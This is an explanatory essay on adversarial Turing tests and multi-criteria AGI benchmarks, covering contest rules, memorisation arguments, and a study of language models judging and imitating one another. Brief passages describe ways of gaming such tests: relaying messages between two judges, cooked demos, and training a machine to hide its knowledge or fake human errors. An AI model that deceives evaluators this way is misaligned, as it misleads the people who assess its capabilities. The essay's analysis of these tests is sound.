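# Adversarial Turing tests and multi-criteria benchmarks as tests of general AI capability

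## What these tests are meant to detect

Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) measure how well a system performs one task, such as labelling photographs or playing chess. A smaller group is meant to detect generality, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Two designs are common in this group. In an adversarial Turing test, a judge converses with hidden partners and tries as hard as possible to tell the machine from the humans. In a composite test, a single system must meet several different criteria, such as passing a conversation test and a school exam, solving language puzzles and playing a video game. Both designs are used in public bets and forecasts about the arrival of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), whose outcomes depend on the exact wording of the rules.

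### Skill at a task, and the ability to acquire it

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without most of the abilities that chess was thought to require. Chess had for decades looked like a good test of machine intelligence. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that it involves reasoning, search, planning, memory and several kinds of learning, and people assumed that a program would need all of these to play well. Programs like Deep Blue look ahead through possible moves and replies, score each resulting position, and pick the move that leaves them best off if the opponent answers as well as possible. Chollet (2019) writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but neither the program nor the knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

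The assumption that skill at chess is a sign of wider ability was reasonable because it holds for people. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability to learn that they could have applied to law or the violin instead. Deep Blue's engineers did the learning themselves and built the results into the program, so the program's skill was not a sign of the same ability.

Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with prior knowledge, which engineers write into the system, or with training data. For example, a program could consist of little more than an enormous table of game situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, it would play the move listed for the nearest one in the table. With enough entries, it would play any video game as well as its owner likes, but it would be helpless at everything else. In a real case, OpenAI's system Five learned the team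 game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably. It also played only a cut-down version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

Chollet separates skill from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His measure depends on the range of tasks, how much the system knew at the start, how much experience it then needed, and how far the tasks differ from what it had met before. If two chess players are equally strong, but one reached that level in two hundred games and the other in two hundred million, their intelligence is very different on Chollet's account. A chess tournament would not show this difference because it tests only their skill.

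He also grades how far a system's competence reaches:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, since nothing it meets can be new.
- A classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen before shows local generalisation, or robustness.
- A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee would show broad generalisation, or flexibility.
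- Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the case where those tasks span the whole of human experience.

A test question may be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who can then work out the answer and build it into the system. Chollet therefore asks for situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, and he calls success on those "developer-aware" generalisation.

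### Why a longer list of tasks is not enough

AI researchers usually test systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs with known correct outputs and a method for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run, they give every system the same questions, and other laboratories can repeat the results. Competitions built on them, such as the ImageNet contest in image recognition, drove much of the field's progress. But a fixed test also encourages people to optimise for it alone. On Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, winning models are often too specialised to the contest to be used on the practical problem behind it.

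Chollet thinks that testing many tasks at once, as the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE do, changes little. Developers still know the whole list in advance and can prepare for each task, so the benchmark measures several skills instead of one. Intelligence tests for humans rely on people not having practised, a condition that is hard to enforce on a machine. As early as the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY could solve geometric puzzles like those in such tests, because its programmer had worked out their abstract form and coded the solution.

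Chollet's own answer was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles meant to require little beyond the basic knowledge that humans have from birth or soon after. By late 2025, the technology news site The Decoder was reporting that the first version was effectively saturated and that the harder second version was being beaten too. One company's system had scored above the human average on the second version, although it had never trained on those particular tasks. Memorisation could not have produced that result, but The Decoder's explanation was that laboratories given a target score and a million-dollar prize will optimise until they reach it. Keeping the individual questions secret stops a system from looking up the answers, but a research team can still spend a year working on that type of question.

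### Turing's imitation game

An older proposal, from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), uses no fixed list of questions. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In the simpler version that people now call the Turing test, a judge converses with hidden partners and must tell the machine from the human, called the foil.

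In Turing's sample dialogue, the judge asks for a sonnet, which the respondent declines to write, then sets a sum and a chess problem. The respondent takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, as a person might. Turing liked the question-and-answer form because it lets the judge raise "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" while excluding looks and voice. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. An average judge with only five minutes makes for a weak test, and people who later wrote rules for serious tests called for more capable judges and longer conversations.

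Chollet objects to using the imitation game to measure intelligence. He thinks Turing meant it as a device in a philosophical argument, and that using it as a test leaves the definition of intelligence to human judges who are unreliable and have no clear definition of their own.

### Looking for stupidity

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, offered a reading of the Turing test that partly answers this complaint. He had argued that he would not accept a pass as definitive evidence of general intelligence if the developers had optimised the system for the test. Critics asked what else he could mean by intelligence. The intuitive definition is that a general intelligence performs well in most environments. Armstrong instead defined it as one that does not perform stupidly in a novel environment. He called this a small change of emphasis, but it means the judge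 can look for a question that the machine handles badly, without needing a theory of intelligence.

Chollet quotes Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that machines might match or beat us at some things but "would inevitably fail in others", and that these failures would show that the machines did not act from understanding.

Armstrong's reason for the reversal was that no algorithm does well in every environment. The formal results behind this are the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern performance averaged over every possible problem. Suppose, for example, that a program has to predict three binary digits, one at a time, and sees each digit after guessing it. Under any fixed rule, each guess is right in exactly four of the eight possible sequences, so every rule averages 1.5 correct guesses out of three. The rule "guess whatever came last" does well on 000 or 111 and badly on 010. Anyone who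 knows the rule can also pick the one sequence that makes every guess wrong. Armstrong similarly argued that a smarter being could always design an environment that penalises a particular algorithm.

If success everywhere is impossible, and nobody could check it anyway, a test can only take samples, and its value depends on how large a space the tester can draw from. Armstrong said that if he had the questions in advance, he could certainly write an algorithm to ace them. But there are too many reasonable conversations for any list of prepared replies to cover, and the judge may start any of them. Even so, he wondered whether the text already on the internet, combined with some cunning algorithms, might be enough to carry on a conversation as well as a human does. He was speculating in 2013, before anyone had built the large language models that learn from such text. He advised testing a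 system outside the domain it was built for, not revealing the test beforehand, and being willing to change the rules.

Readers objected that humans would fail too. One imagined a world in which whatever has happened before is less likely to happen again, so that a person who relied on experience would behave stupidly, and argued that a definition of intelligence that nothing satisfies seems pointless. Another said the example needn't be so exotic, since plenty of people don't know how to find a typo in the code of a web page. Armstrong granted that his criterion was not yet well defined, but answered that generality is a matter of degree. Single humans are stupid in many domains, far more than groups of humans with computers and enough time. He considered it a matter of taste whether to call one human "generally intelligent".

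Chollet reaches much the same view, and he also points out a limit on what the theorems can prove. The theorems give equal weight to every conceivable problem, including those of worlds without any regularity, whereas the problems that arise in our universe are a small and orderly selection. The theorems therefore don't rule out a system that can handle everything people care about. Human ability is uneven even within that selection. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but at finding the *longest* route they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point next.

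In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that humans are not general intelligences at all. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagined a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a fixed but scrambled order. All the information would still be there, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Yampolskiy concludes that a Turing test can detect only human-level intelligence in human domains.

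That seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because it supplies the standard that Armstrong's word "stupidly" lacked. A failure counts against the machine when people given the same question do not fail. The human foils in a Turing test provide that comparison, much as untreated animals do in a drug trial. But the standard depends on which people are chosen, since college students will set a different one from adults picked at random from the world's population.

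### Two ways to build the test

A tester who wants to expose a system's lack of intelligence can let an opponent choose the questions. Developers can't prepare for specific questions because nobody knows what the judge will ask, and the judge can press on weak answers. But the result depends on the judges' skill and is hard to repeat. The tester can instead fix several criteria in advance, different enough that a trick that works for one doesn't help with the rest. This keeps most of the advantages of a benchmark, but it lets developers see the targets, which was Chollet's complaint about multi-task benchmarks. Composite tests therefore tend to need further conditions, such as a cap on practice material or a requirement that one integrated system do everything.

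Metaculus, a forecasting site where users predict whether or when events will happen, has questions based on both designs. One is about an adversarial test. Another, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, uses a definition closer to established benchmarks, which, according to its text, "sets an arguably somewhat lower bar".

A few sets of rules recur in discussions of these tests. An annual chatbot contest offered the Loebner silver prize, which was never awarded, for the first program that judges could not tell from a human in typed conversation. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the terms of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which Manifold's *AGI When?* credits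 to Matthew Barnett, requires all judges and human foils to be experts on the ways AI systems fail. Metaculus also has two questions with four criteria each. The weaker is the benchmark-based one just quoted. The stronger is *When will the first general AI system be devised*, whose criteria, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, include assembling a model car.

Adversarial Turing tests and multi-criteria benchmarks overlap in practice, because each of the four-part questions includes a Turing test. In the weaker question, the Turing test is the only criterion that involves an opponent, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates it the hardest of the four for that reason.

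## How an adversarial judge finds a weakness

An adversarial judge uses each answer to decide what to ask next, while a judge who asks twenty unrelated questions gets a sample of what the machine can do. Suppose the judge describes a house and asks for directions from the kitchen to the front door, and the machine says left instead of right. People make that mistake too, so it proves little, but the judge can now guess that the machine loses track of where things are. In the next question, someone in the hall turns round twice, and the machine has to work out which side the piano is on. If the answer is right, the judge drops the guess and tries another subject. If it is wrong or oddly vague, the judge asks harder questions about layouts.

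### What aimed questions are worth

Suppose the machine fails on 2% of all the questions a judge might ask. A judge who asks twenty random questions catches it with probability 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Now suppose all its failures are on questions about layouts, which make up a tenth of the total, so it fails on 20% of those. A judge who has found this weakness and asks twenty questions about layouts catches it with probability 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. For a 95% chance of catching the machine, a judge needs 149 random questions but only 14 about layouts.

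The judge also needs questions to find the region. A judge who uses ten of the twenty to search still has an 89% chance of exposing a failure with the other ten. But outright failures are too rare to guide the search, since a judge asking at random would need fifty questions on average to find the first one. The judge has to rely on answers that are doubtful but not wrong, and on knowledge of how such machines usually fail, which is why some rules specify expert judges.

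These figures hold only if the answers are independent and the judge recognises every failure. If there is a 20% chance that the machine can't handle layouts at all, and it otherwise handles them perfectly, asking twenty questions about them catches it no more often than asking one. A judge who notices only half of the failures catches the machine 88% of the time with questions inside the weak region, and 18% of the time with random questions.

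A single mistake isn't proof, either, because humans also make mistakes. If human foils get 1% of the layout questions wrong, about 18% of them will make at least one mistake in twenty questions. Waiting for a second mistake mostly solves this problem, because the machine makes at least two 93% of the time, while a foil does so less than 2% of the time.

The result still depends on the judge. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected in 1995 that when a machine passes, nobody can tell whether it is intelligent or the judge wasn't clever enough to ask informative questions (reported in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, 2023).

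### A machine that has memorised every conversation

Even a clever judge hears only a few answers, so a pass is evidence of generality only if those answers indicate how the machine would have handled everything else. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even sensible answers to every possible question would not show intelligence.

He first left the judge out, because judges can reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines, looked for key words and answered "My father is afraid of everybody" with a stock reply about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

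Block then imagined a machine that doesn't depend on a gullible judge. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. It repeats this after each of the judge's sentences, choosing only from conversations that match everything typed so far. This machine would give sensible answers to anything for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other board.

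He put the number of conversations at around 10^1500, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He didn't see this as a problem, because the machine only has to be logically possible to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to answer sensibly. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even this, and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, whatever its inner processes are.

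### The test as an interactive proof

The size of Block's machine matters a great deal when testing real machines. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is conceivable but argues that a Turing test can rule it out in practice. He compares the test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a verifier questions a prover until the chance of being fooled is tiny.

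For example, a prover claims that two enormous networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles its layout, and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures differ, a capable prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the scrambled copy contains no clue and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2^k, so a prover whose claim is false has about a one in a million chance of passing twenty rounds.

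A judge can use repeated conversations in the same way. Shieber counts a machine as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. If the judge draws k sequences at random, a machine without that capacity will respond sensibly to more than three-quarters of them with probability less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. More generally, if the capacity requires sensible responses to at least a fraction *a* of all sequences, and the pass mark is a higher fraction *b*, the bound is e^(−ck), where c = (b − a)²/(2(1 − a)).

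Generalising from a sample of conversations to all possible conversations rules out memorisation. The storage needed for a list of conversations grows in proportion to the list, but the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber takes a physics estimate that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits and rounds it up to 10^200 to be safe. English carries about one bit per character, so this storage would run out at conversations of about 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe held 10^1200 bits, conversations of 800 words would exhaust it. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and he leaves open whether some other argument against the test succeeds.

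A transcript is weak evidence for anyone except the judge, because only the judge knows whether the questions were unplanned. A judge who keeps to subjects the programmers have prepared will produce an equally impressive transcript, known in the field as a "cooked demo". A machine can also cheat by taking two tests at once. Shieber gives a six-line program that forwards each judge's messages to the other, so that both judges are talking to a human.

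### Systems trained on conversation

Shieber's counting argument excludes only machines that store whole conversations. Block had already sketched a machine that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would only have to do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. Training a large language model compresses a vast amount of text into a much smaller set of numbers, and the model computes each reply from these numbers and the conversation so far. The model stays well within Shieber's storage limit, but it may still answer well mainly because it learned from thousands of similar exchanges.

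The error bound also requires judges to draw their questions evenly from the space of all possible sequences, but real judges ask about childhood, work and the weather. People also write about these topics online, so the questions and the training text come from much the same part of that space. A commenter on *The flawed Turing test*, an earlier post by Armstrong, noted that childhood is the one predictable topic in a test with no syllabus, and that programmers can prepare a convincing childhood story.

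Shieber's threshold is also generous. A machine that failed every question about layouts would still handle the other nine-tenths of the space and pass his version of the test almost every time. Those failures count heavily by Armstrong's standard of not behaving stupidly, and an adversarial judge who found them would ask about nothing else. Shieber notes that a judge who builds new questions on earlier answers could, in theory, make errors far rarer.

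The commenter on Armstrong's post also suggested a way to expose stored replies. The judge asks which is heavier, a big toe or a 747, then which is heavier, a symphony or a sonnet, and finally which of those two questions was more metaphorical. Programmers could prepare for either of the first two questions, but the third depends on both, which squares the number of replies they would have to store. This defeats a lookup table, but it is much less of a threat to a language model, which can compute its answer from the whole conversation.

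A judge testing a language model does better to ask for something whose quality anyone can check. Armstrong expected the first machines that passed to be specialised chatterbots. Their plans would sound good but fail, because they would be other people's plans with small changes. He compared these machines to pupils who impress a school inspector after three years of studying only the inspector's usual questions. He would have been far more impressed by a pass from a machine designed to track rats across a city, since nobody would have prepared it for conversation. By that reasoning, a pass by a language model is weaker evidence of general capability than a pass by almost any other system.

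### Questions about living in a human body

A judge can also look for signs that the partner isn't human, regardless of its abilities. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French accepted Turing's claim that a machine able to pass the test would be intelligent. He separated this from Turing's other claim, that people would soon be able to build such a machine.

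French's objection rests on "subcognitive" questions, which probe associations that people form over a lifetime without thinking about them. For example, a judge might ask whether a wet sleeve is more annoying than a stone in the shoe, or which of two made-up words would better suit a soft blanket. Nobody studies the answers, but people who have lived in similar bodies tend to agree on them. French compared the Turing test to a test for flight that a subject passes only if its movements on a radar screen look exactly like a seagull's. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) points out that helicopters, bats and beetles would all fail this test.

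*Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) argues that typed questions can reveal even physical differences between the candidates, so a harder version of the Turing test that also compares their bodies is unnecessary. Only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human could pass, so French considered the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence.

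A year later, *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) reported that a program without a body could answer a sample of French's questions using statistics from about 350 million web pages. People constantly write about what they feel and what reminds them of what, so their associations show up in the words they put together. Language models learn from far more text, and French probably underestimated how much a machine could learn without a body. His complaint about what the questions measure is stronger. A machine that answers them as a person would has shown that it knows a lot about people, but a machine that doesn't may still be excellent at solving unfamiliar problems.

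### Failures of ability and mere differences

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of this problem. Suppose all agents of one kind share a password, and a judge of that kind asks for it. An imitator without the password fails, no matter how capable it is. French's questions work the same way, except that the imitator lacks a human childhood rather than a password.

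A judge may identify a machine by a failure of ability or by a mere difference from people, but only failures of ability are evidence about how general the machine's abilities are. A machine shows such a failure when it contradicts itself, forgets what the judge said earlier or reasons badly about a simple but unfamiliar situation. Mere differences include a recognisable style, refusals that the developer trained into the system, and knowing more than a person plausibly would. A partner who instantly multiplies two eight-digit numbers and then explains Estonian grammar is probably a machine, but these abilities are not weaknesses.

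It can be hard to tell whether a giveaway reveals a weakness. A refusal may hide an inability, and a wrong sum may be a deliberate imitation of human error, as perhaps in Turing's sample dialogue. One check is to show the answer to someone who doesn't know who wrote it and ask only whether it is a good answer. This reader will still object to a contradiction but usually not to an odd turn of phrase.

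If judges may use any giveaway to identify the machine, a developer who wants it to pass has to train it to hide some of its knowledge and write more like a person, which does not make it more general.

### AI systems as judges

Mitropolsky and colleagues put AI systems in every role. The judge is a language model, and its hidden partner is either another copy of itself or a different model imitating it, with equal probability. The imitator passes if the judge does no better than guessing, within a small allowance. The test has no fixed set of questions. The researchers ran 2,160 games with nine models available in late April 2026, and scored each model on how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly.

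The main result is that the scores rank the models much as three established leaderboards do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored highest, between 0.73 and 0.77, and three smaller or weaker models scored lowest, below 0.48. But DeepSeek V3.2 finished above Grok 4.20, which ranks higher on all three leaderboards.

GPT-5.4 was the best imitator but a poor judge. It rejected imitations by Gemini and Claude Opus in 75 of 78 games, but it also rejected copies of itself in 32 of 39. Over all its games it was right only 55% of the time. Turing foresaw this problem in a 1952 radio discussion that Shieber quotes. He wanted the jury to deal with a real man some of the time, because otherwise it could say "It must be a machine" without proper consideration.

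Longer conversations helped strong judges. When Gemini was imitating Claude Opus, Claude's success rate as judge rose from 40% with one question to 90% with three or more. In the reverse pairing, Gemini's rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% within three to five questions. The small model Ministral 8B, judging Gemini, failed nearly every time, regardless of the number of questions. This is consistent with the idea that questioning is a search that takes skill, but the samples were small and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better-aimed questions from the effect of more questions.

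The judges relied heavily on mere differences. They asked at least one question about identity, style or similar signatures in 88.5% of the conversations analysed. They asked at least one question testing ability in mathematics, logic, science, coding or facts in 62.6%, but they tested ability without also asking about signatures in only 7.2%. The researchers then told some judges to ignore style and identity and test ability, and told others to do the same using hard questions. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6, as judge, caught three of the imitators.

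| Imitator | No restriction | Style and identity excluded | Also told to ask hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 40 | 1 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Ministral 8B | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

When Claude ignored style, it could still detect Ministral, the lowest-ranked model, but it almost never detected Gemini, which is about as capable as Claude. Hard questions didn't help every judge. They lowered Gemini's success in judging Qwen from 22 of 25 to 15 of 25.

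Mitropolsky and colleagues say that agreement with the leaderboards doesn't establish that their game measures general intelligence. Another of their experiments supports this caution. When they let the imitator question a copy of the target before the game, Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus went from clearly distinguishable to essentially indistinguishable. A short interview can't have made Gemini much more capable, so Claude had probably been detecting how little Gemini knew about how Claude usually responds.

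## The rules of a long adversarial Turing test

Adversarial judges need time and freedom to follow up suspicious answers, and the rules determine how much of each they get. The organisers of the first public Turing test contest, in 1991, gave their judges very little of either.

### The Loebner contest of 1991

In 1990 Hugh Loebner pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose responses nobody could tell from a human's. According to the Loebner Prize website, the most human-like program each year would win a bronze medal and some money, however unconvincing it was. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, at which Shieber was a referee.

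The prize committee thought no program of the time had the slightest chance in an open conversation, so it added two restrictions. Each hidden partner would discuss only one topic, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited ten judges and the human foils through a newspaper job advertisement, choosing people with no special expertise in computer science. On the day, computer faults reduced the number of foils from four to two, alongside six programs. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines.

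Each judge ranked the eight partners from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were human. On average, both human foils ranked above all six programs, but five of the ten judges put Joseph Weintraub's program on the human side. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so judges could take its nonsense for whimsy. When one judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, it gave an old saying about the weather and then turned the judge's own sentence into a question, much as Weizenbaum's program had done in the 1960s. Three judges took one of the foils for a computer. She had chosen to talk about Shakespeare, and at least one judge thought no human would know so much about him.

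The shortage of foils caused some of the errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two partners were human. Only two foils were left, so a judge who mistook one of them for a machine also had to call a program human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, accepted that this could have forced two of the mistakes.

After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this broke the ban on trickery. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, but the ban ruled that out too. The rules therefore forbade the questions most likely to expose the winning program.

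The limit on topics was also hard to apply. The referees couldn't agree whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo counted as one about Washington. Shieber thought the limit was pointless too, because it narrowed the subject without simplifying the task. Withdrawing money from a bank account is a limited task that a machine can do, but talking freely about finance is nearly as open-ended as talking about anything.

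Shieber concluded that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology was far too immature for such a prize. He compared it to an imaginary yearly prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes, and because the next contest is only a year away, everyone else builds bigger springs. A real prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959, succeeded within twenty years because the task was just beyond what engineers could do. Shieber would have preferred to give Loebner's money to researchers for original discoveries. In 1992 Weintraub won again with the same strategy, under the topic "men vs. women".

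### Five sets of rules

The contest later dropped its limits on topics and added a third medal. Powers (1998), in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize*, explains that a program would win the silver medal and $25,000 for passing the text-only test, and the gold medal for passing a version with sound and images. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a program had to fool half the judges to win silver, although some later accounts differ.

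By 2014 the finals had four judges, four programs and four foils. *Who's there?*, an account by one of that year's judges published by Canterbury Christ Church University, describes four 25-minute rounds. In each, he held two typed conversations at once, one with a program and one with a foil, and could discuss whatever he liked. The organisers picked the finalists beforehand, and by 2018 they did so with twenty preset questions. In *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018), a program called Aidan scored zero for replying "really, tell me more" when asked for consent to record the conversation. The selection stage had no follow-up questions, but a judge in the finals could have asked Aidan to explain its reply.

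The table compares the silver medal rules with Turing's forecast and three later sets of rules.

| Rules | Judges and foils | Time | Medium | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast (1950) | An average judge and one foil | 5 minutes | Typed text | The judge is right no more than 70% of the time |
| Loebner silver, as run to 2018 | Four judges, four foils | Four rounds of 25 minutes, each shared by a program and a foil | Typed text | The program fools half the judges |
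| Kurzweil–Kapor bet (2002) | Three judges, three foils | Two hours for each interview, 24 hours of interviews a trial | Typed text | At least two judges call the computer human, and its median rank is at least as high as that of two foils |
| Barnett's test (2022) | Any number, all expert in current AI and its failures | At least two hours | Any that allows natural language | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the foils |
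| Metaculus's stronger question | Any number, with judges told to ask difficult questions that favour humans | Two hours | Text, images and audio | No figure given; the site's administrators decide whether the test was well designed |

### Time and expertise

The last section's example of a machine that fails a fifth of questions about layouts suggests how long a conversation needs to be. A judge would have to ask it 14 of these questions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At one question a minute, a two-hour conversation leaves time for 14 questions on each of eight subjects. A Loebner judge who divided 25 minutes equally between two partners wouldn't have time to ask either one 14 questions. In five minutes, a judge would miss the weakness a third of the time even if every question was about layouts.

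A long conversation also allows new kinds of questions. The judge can return to something the partner mentioned an hour earlier, or teach the partner an invented game and see whether its play improves.

But long tests are tiring. Under the rules that Kurzweil published, each judge interviews four candidates for a total of eight hours, and each foil spends six hours answering questions. A tired foil may well give the short, bland replies that judges expect from a machine. Barnett's rules, read strictly, don't guarantee that any judge gets a long interview. He calls a test "long" if the AI communicates with "judges" for at least two consecutive hours, so ten judges could share those two hours and question the machine for twelve minutes each. He presumably didn't mean this, but the organisers of a real test would need to rule it out.

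Barnett calls a test "informed" if all the judges and foils have an expert understanding of contemporary AI and the ways it fails. This addresses the main weakness of the 1991 contest, where people who knew Weizenbaum's program could easily spot its tricks but the judges often couldn't. The Loebner organisers came to a similar view, and by 1998, according to Powers, half the judges were experts in AI. They didn't always follow it, though, and University of Bedfordshire's *2014 Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists the television presenter James May among that year's judges.

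Expertise in the wrong subject doesn't help a judge much. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote a program called PARRY that imitated a paranoid patient. He gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with the program and with real patients, and they did no better than chance at telling them apart. Shieber explains that paranoid people often give unresponsive or irrelevant answers, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. The psychiatrists also couldn't ask their own questions, because they had only the transcripts. A judge who knows how programs fail and can question them directly is much harder to fool this way.

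Kurzweil's rules do not require the judges to be experts. A committee of three chooses the judges, with one member representing each side of the bet and a third taking the middle ground. Kapor's side can press for demanding judges and Kurzweil's side can resist, so the difficulty of the test will depend partly on which judges the committee chooses.

### Foils who want to be recognised

Under Barnett's definition of "adversarial", the judges must make a good-faith attempt to unmask the AI, and the foils must make a good-faith attempt to show that they are human. Both groups fail if the AI passes. A foil who jokes about being a robot or answers carelessly makes the AI look better even though it hasn't improved. Metaculus's administrators would therefore try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules.

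In Metaculus's version for its stronger question, only the judges have adversarial instructions. The foils' efforts matter too, because an expert foil can deliberately do things that current machines do badly. Suppose a judge asks both partners to invent a rule for sorting a list of words. A foil who knows that machines tend to choose obvious rules can choose a strange one and explain it. In the 1991 contest, by contrast, one foil's extensive knowledge of Shakespeare made that foil look more like a machine.

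Kurzweil's rules also require that the judges not know the foils personally or by reputation. Foils may not use a computer to enhance their intelligence, so they can't pass the judge's questions to a chatbot. Foils and the machine may both invent their life histories, so the judge gains no advantage from checking facts about a person.

The choice of foils also sets the level the machine has to reach. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined the arrival of AGI using an adversarial test against a human in the top 5%, with access to experts on various topics. A machine that could imitate an average adult might fail this test because it knew too little. But a machine facing ordinary foils has a reason to hide what it knows. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner contest five times, pointed out that a program doesn't sound very human if it gives the exact population of Norway.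 Saying it had no idea would sound more human but wouldn't show any intelligence.

### Text, pictures and sound

Typed text keeps the judge from identifying a machine by its appearance or voice. Critics complained that it also made the test too shallow, so Loebner added the audio-visual condition to the gold medal. Powers connects the condition to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's argument that words have no real meaning for a system unless some of them connect to things it has seen, touched or done. If so, only something like a robot could pass even an unrestricted typed test.

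Powers notes that experience could show whether Harnad is right. If he is, the first machine to pass the typed test should also pass a test of how it deals with the physical world. If he is wrong, several years will probably separate the two. Powers proposed a version of show-and-tell in which the examiner hands each participant an object to examine with whatever senses they have. A deaf person given a CD player could still explain what it is for, so the test wouldn't penalize people for lacking one particular sense.

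As a compromise on the medium, Metaculus's stronger question lets participants exchange the kinds of files that people send in messaging apps. A judge could send a photograph of a crowded shelf and ask which book someone could remove without anything falling over. This tests abilities that a typed conversation tests only indirectly. But the extra media also give judges more ways to recognise a machine that have nothing to do with its ability. For example, a judge might notice an artificial tone in a recorded voice even though the machine's answer was excellent.

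### How hard the pass rules are

Even a perfect imitator would miss the silver medal in the Loebner finals almost a third of the time. To win it, an entrant must fool at least two of the four judges. No judge could do better than guess, so the imitator would fool each one with probability 1/2. It would fool none of them in 1 case out of 16 and exactly one in 4 cases out of 16, so it would miss the medal with probability 5/16, or about 31%.

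A poor imitator has a fair chance of passing under the same rule. If a program fools each judge only 20% of the time, it fools none of them with probability 0.8^4, or 41%, and exactly one with probability 4 × 0.2 × 0.8^3, which is also 41%. It passes the remaining 18% of the time. If it entered four yearly contests, it would have a 55% chance of passing at least one.

Kurzweil's rule has two parts. First, each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine, and the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Second, each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle of its three ranks, must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

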